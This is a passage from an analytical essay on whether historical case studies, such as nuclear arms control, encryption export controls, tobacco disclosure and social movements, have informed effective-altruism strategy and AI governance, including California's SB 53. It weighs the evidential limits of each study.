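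Baker mostly agreed that past campaigns by allies are the best guide to how such campaigns would fare today. He said he was objecting to the cruder habit of extrapolating from every past gain by an excluded group. He added that the absence of allies is also informative, because it suggests that sympathy often fails to produce a movement when a lot of money is at stake. Both points seem fair. His cases undermine the idea that progress is automatic, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a determined campaign for animals or future people would succeed.

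The Sentience Institute had chosen its cases with allies in mind, including the movements against slavery, abortion and the death penalty. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) drew together its five completed studies and several by other researchers. Harris thought strategic lessons from a single case deserve little weight, because causes may work differently elsewhere, but that a correlation which recurs across movements deserves more trust. He therefore scored each movement on 43 measures and looked for correlations. For example, the successful movements tended to rely less on campaigns against companies and more on education and changing attitudes.

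There are too few cases for the correlations to be strong evidence. Forty-three measures can form 903 pairs, and if none of them were related, testing every pair at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce about 45 "significant" results. Harris did not test every pair. He also discarded some correlations he believed were misleading, and he treated the statistics as only one input to his judgement. A commenter had suggested the same analysis for Loke's ratings, but with six cases a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to meet the 5 per cent threshold.

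### Four technologies matched to AI

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, Michael Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He wanted to know which of them AI would resemble under different assumptions about how it develops, rather than to find a cause they had in common. He chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from the way each was governed, and also because they differ in useful ways.

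| Technology | Serious safety or security risks | Civilian and military uses | High barriers to developing it | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (around 1975) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks parts of the nuclear model, perhaps including an international agency, may be useful if AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies that work by consensus, as they did with the internet.

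Vermeer treats encryption as a warning for the hardest scenario, in which AI is dangerous and almost anyone can develop it. For about two decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Determined foreign users got it anyway, American software companies probably lost sales, and the deliberately weakened versions left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. He prefers the example of genetic engineering, where researchers paused certain experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules through trusted scientific bodies.

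His own table makes this preference hard to accept as it stands. Genetic engineers work with cell cultures and human subjects, which regulators can track, whereas encryption consists mostly of software and knowledge. AI that anyone could build on ordinary computers would be closer to encryption in this respect. Scientific consensus also worked less well the second time. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, despite his country's rules and earlier public warnings, and other researchers who knew about the work had not stopped it.

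Vermeer concluded that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". His comparison is most useful for showing which facts about AI a policy depends on. For instance, someone who proposes an international agency modelled on the nuclear one should be able to name the equipment its inspectors would monitor. The comparison covers only one or two technologies for each scenario, so it can't show how often a given approach works.

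### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts, whose study had struck Aird as thorough, tried to count how often other technologies had improved abruptly, to learn whether AI might do so on the way to human-level ability. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, then 100 years' worth of progress has arrived in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

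The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. They checked 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

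Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. They offered between $50 and $500 for good examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts described the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency of such jumps in similar trends.

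The study is still better protected against selection on the outcome than Loke's, because the researchers kept the trends in which they found no jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more, although Grace (2020) noted in *Discontinuous progress in history* that two trends are not very many.

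The count also depends on what the researchers measured and how they extended the earlier trend. The atomic bomb was a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but it was not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if the earlier trend in ship size is treated as steady or exponential. But warships were already growing faster than exponentially, and measured against that trend, its lead was only 11 to 13 years.

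Large, robust jumps seem rarer when measured against time than when measured as a share of progress. Grace reported that they occurred about once per thousand years in an average trend, but they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in that trend. If jumps depend more on how much progress people make than on how many years pass, the share of progress is the better guide to a fast-moving field.

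AI Impacts could estimate a frequency only because it had a list of trends to use as the denominator. Loke had no such list when claiming that self-governance of risky technology is rare. Loke's explanation was that powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses are themselves rare, and that governments developed many of them. If so, private scientists and companies may have restrained themselves fairly often when they had the chance. To find out, a researcher would have to list dangerous technologies in private hands, selecting them without regard to what happened next, and then count how many of their developers tried to govern themselves.

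## Whether historical research changes decisions, and how far its lessons carry over to AI

Aird suspected in 2020 that people in effective altruism had based big decisions on brief historical analyses. Researchers have since written many longer ones, but it is hard to find a decision that any of them clearly changed.

### What the movement did with the research

Aird suggested to Harris that historical researchers might be most useful as resident experts, whom others could consult about particular decisions. Harris was doubtful, because off the top of his head he could recall only two occasions when anyone had asked him for advice based on his case studies. He also didn't think he was much better placed than other people to say what the evidence implied for one organisation's choices. He thought a case study gives weak evidence on many strategic questions, so people who don't read at least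 a summary miss much of its value.

Harris even worried that the Sentience Institute's studies were too deep and rigorous, and that this had put off most of their potential readers. Aird had complained of the opposite problem. They may both be right, if people trust short analyses too much and don't read the longer, more reliable ones. Still, two requests is a poor measure of influence, because Harris was relying on memory, his main audience was animal advocates, and a campaigner who changes plans after reading a study has no reason to write to its author.

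Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Intelsat study, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum which historical research had guided action. The replies mostly named topics and studies but no decisions that these had changed. One person listed summaries of past movements, including the Spanish Enlightenment and the campaign for women's rights, but wasn't sure how much they had guided anyone. Another suggested work on the collapse of civilisations, then wondered what counted as historical research, since almost any judgement based on past data might. A third would be "kind of shocked" if history in the strict sense, establishing what happened and how to divide it into periods, directly guided action. This person thought it was useful mostly as evidence for other researchers. If so, its influence will be hard to trace, because decision-makers will encounter historians' findings through somebody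 else's forecast or policy paper.

Lara Thurnherr, a recent graduate in history and philosophy, tried to bring historians and policy researchers together. In *Call for Cruxes by Rhyme, a Longtermist History Consultancy*, Thurnherr (2023) offered free historical help to people working on AI governance for a trial period of three to six months. Clients would submit the questions on which their conclusions depended. Thurnherr argued that it is more efficient for a trained person to read biographies, because the details that explain pivotal decisions are buried among anecdotes. In one hypothetical example, a client writing about how California might regulate AI wanted to know how much governors' advisers had influenced earlier attempts to regulate technology.

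On 6 April 2023 Thurnherr paused submissions because so many had arrived. AI governance researchers evidently wanted historical help, at least when it was free, but nobody can tell from the number of requests whether the answers changed anyone's conclusions.

Aird's team at Rethink Priorities seems to have produced little historical research. The clearest example is part of a 2023 report by Oliver Guest, who thanked Aird and Baker, among others. Guest wanted to know how feasible it would be for the United States and China to agree on rules for training powerful AI models. To estimate how long the negotiations would take, he averaged the times for five groups of past agreements, giving more weight to those he thought more relevant.

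| Group of past agreements | Weight | Average time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

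The weighted average is about 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened governments to act faster. Without the safeguards agreements, the average is 3.3 years. Guest timed those agreements from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its agreement took effect, so their figure includes delays that the other figures leave out.

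All of these agreements succeeded, so they are a reasonable basis for estimating how long a successful negotiation lasts, but not how often negotiations succeed. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that countries conclude and found none. He had to use his own judgement to estimate the chance that the two countries would negotiate seriously, which he put at about 40 per cent if leaders and the public in both had become alarmed about AI and longtermists pushed hard for an agreement. Loke lacked the same kind of denominator for self-governance.

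Guest did at least spell out a path to impact, which Aird's friend had found missing from some of the 2020 topics. In Guest's account, if an agreement would take longer than the time left before a possible catastrophe, people should put less effort into such agreements or look for ways to speed them up.

Historical research can also reach people who may later make decisions through teaching. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, compiled excerpts for its students in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The excerpts cover Zaidi and Dafoe's work on the Baruch Plan, including their list of differences between nuclear technology and AI, and part of a book by Paul Scharre on why some weapons bans hold. Scharre argues that countries observe a ban mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that simple rules work best.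 In the Second World War, European armies followed the rule of "no gas" against one another, but Britain and Germany abandoned their restraint over bombing civilians, partly because that rule was harder to state clearly.

A student could apply Scharre's argument to proposals to cap the computing power that developers use to train AI. A cap is a matter of degree, so on that argument rivals would struggle to converge on one without talking. It might still work in a negotiated treaty with inspections, as numerical limits on missiles did. The compilation gives students material for this kind of argument, but as a reading list it is evidence only of what the organisers thought worth reading.

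### The California report and SB 53

The best-documented official use of historical research in AI governance comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety rules on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used both history and technical evidence about AI. They argued that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

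Bommasani and colleagues examined three cases at length. One was the early internet, which engineers designed for a small, trusted community, with security as a secondary concern. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread to 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, yet the insecure conventions survived into the commercial internet. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that early design choices are hard to reverse, so governments should act while a technology is still taking shape.

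Tobacco companies confirmed in internal research that smoking was harmful, but stressed uncertainty in public. Even after the Surgeon General linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, they lobbied successfully to keep the first compulsory warning to a single line. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's own researchers later predicted global warming quite accurately, but the oil industry told the public that such projections were speculative. From these cases Bommasani and colleagues drew the principle of "trust but verify", under which AI companies should disclose what they know about risks and independent assessors should check it.

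They did not suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies, and noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks. They also gave three brief examples of regulation that worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) and explained how each differs from AI. A state can regulate the pesticides and buildings inside its borders more easily than software that crosses them. Drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. Americans also argued about seat belts for decades, which would be far too long for AI.

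The choice of cases is a bigger problem than these differences. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a sensible way to find lessons. But tobacco and oil are both industries that hid serious harm, so these cases can't show how often companies do this, or how much compulsory disclosure would have helped. Even after the 1964 finding on lung cancer was public, the tobacco companies got the weak warning they wanted. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency isn't enough on its own, so they also want independent checks.

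In their successful cases, the government set a standard for the product itself. Regulators assess the toxicity of pesticides, building codes prescribe the height of a stair, and since 1968 the federal government has required carmakers to fit seat belts. Someone who started from these examples might instead recommend minimum safety standards for AI, with disclosure as a supplement.

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not specify how safe a model must be. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law builds on the expert report's recommendations, but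 does not mention the historical cases.

Legislative staff did use a historical comparison to justify a particular clause of a bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. To explain why developers should publish a report on each new model, the staff cited the tobacco companies' concealment and quoted the lesson that Bommasani and colleagues had drawn from it.

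The tobacco case probably did not produce the clause. Before Newsom commissioned the report, Wiener's vetoed bill was already meant to make developers' safety practices more transparent and to protect whistleblowers. The tobacco case gave legislators another argument for something Wiener already wanted. Independent checking was the main lesson of the oil case, but legislators responded to opposition by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Large developers only have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

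The report may have mattered more by giving Newsom grounds to sign a narrower bill after his veto. He had asked for policy based on evidence and science, and the report supplied evidence from people with considerable standing. But it contained a lot of technical evidence as well as history, and the official record doesn't show how much the historical cases contributed.

### Whether AI is too different

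If a government tried to apply a historical lesson to AI, critics would object that AI is too unlike earlier technologies. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Google DeepMind (2023) accepted that analogies could be a useful start, but recommended first working out which benefits and risks need international management, then what governance functions they require, and only then which organisations could perform them.

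A difference between a historical case and AI matters only if it affects whatever made the old policy succeed or fail, so critics of an analogy need an accurate explanation of the past as much as its supporters do. For instance, people often point out that AI has had no Hiroshima to frighten governments into cooperating. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* agrees that AI has had no such event, but rejects as too simple the story that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If that shock mattered less than people think, the lack of a similar one for AI also matters less.

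Hatz gave the fullest reply to the objection in her 2025 review of research that draws on the nuclear precedent. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. The 43 works she included were all mainly about AI risks or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, and made recommendations about AI. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory.

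These rules suit a review of lessons, but they favour people who found the comparison useful. They would have excluded a critic who argued that nuclear history holds no lessons and so recommended nothing. Even so, many of the 43 works criticise particular uses of nuclear history.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The strength of the objection varies widely across these areas. Proposals for an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) face sharp criticism, partly because inspectors would find it hard to monitor software and partly because the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement. Researchers on domestic regulation are much more optimistic. They borrow from rules for nuclear power stations,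 such as those that make the operator liable for accidents, cap that liability and require insurance. It matters less here that private companies develop AI, because a power station is a civilian business under a safety regulator.

Hatz mainly argues that a precedent can be useful without being very similar. It can supply concepts for thinking about strategy, show mistakes to avoid, and widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. She cites the radical proposals of the 1940s as an example of the last use, because they make it easier to suggest something equally ambitious for AI.

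The argument works well for concepts. Hatz describes a study by Stafford and colleagues that combined the dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of patent races. In their model, investment in safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This is worth investigating even for someone who doesn't believe that AI is like a bomb. But evidence from the Cold War can't show whether AI companies behave this way.

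Warnings are more complicated because Hatz includes two kinds. Some concern policies that worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI because a necessary condition is missing, so they rest on a difference between the two technologies. Others rest on a similarity, such as the warning against lopsided terms that Boudreaux and colleagues drew from the Baruch Plan. That warning applies to AI only if such terms caused the original failure, which Zaidi and Dafoe give reason to doubt, and if today's governments would react in the same way.

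Of these uses of history, widening the range of options gives the least support to any single option. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause the training of the most advanced models, takes ideas from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, export controls and the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It calls these examples "scaffolding for imagining" how a pause might work, which is fair. But a proposal modelled on a famous treaty can wrongly appear to have been tested already. Aird's view that case studies are best at suggesting hypotheses fits all of these uses, since none of them shows that a policy would work.

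A researcher can test whether a lesson carries over to AI by listing the conditions that the old policy depended on and checking them one at a time. Controls on uranium and plutonium work because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without such material, few facilities can produce it, and inspectors can detect it. Advanced AI chips meet the first two conditions fairly well, since training a leading model takes large numbers of them and a few companies dominate their supply. They are harder to detect because, as Sastry and colleagues point out in a paper that Hatz reviews, chips are not radioactive. Sastry and colleagues add that trained models can leak, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. The nuclear precedent is therefore moderately encouraging for limits on who can train a powerful model, but of little help once somebody has copied one.

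The answers may soon change. In his comparison for RAND, Vermeer advised policymakers to keep watching for changes in the technology. Hatz noticed that as AI advanced, researchers had moved from studying the discovery of fission to studying later treaties and regulators, and suggested that the most relevant analogy might change faster than anyone can finish the research. It therefore makes sense to publish the list of conditions with the conclusion, so that others can recheck the conclusion when the technology changes.

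Julia Morse, a political scientist, takes a similar approach to institutions. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025), her talk there on 30 April 2025 was meant to offer a framework for deciding if, when and how to borrow from historical examples in designing AI governance. She starts from the view that each international body grew out of particular political opportunities and constraints, many of which fit AI poorly. Her earlier research on the Financial Action Task Force illustrates this. The task force publishes a list of countries that do too little against illicit finance, and governments have changed their laws because markets punish the countries on it. A similar list for AI safety would need someone to impose the punishment, perhaps the companies that sell chips or cloud computing.

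Two days after the talk, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a design that borrows from nuclear, aviation and climate bodies. Experts with no direct ties to government or industry would write an annual report, and a council of 40 countries would approve it. Governments also approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, but that panel works by consensus and takes several years over each major assessment. Under the proposal, working groups would report twice a year, and two-thirds of the council could amend or approve the annual report when consensus fails. Both changes suit a fast-moving technology. But the climate panel's history can't show whether powerful governments would accept a vote they might lose.
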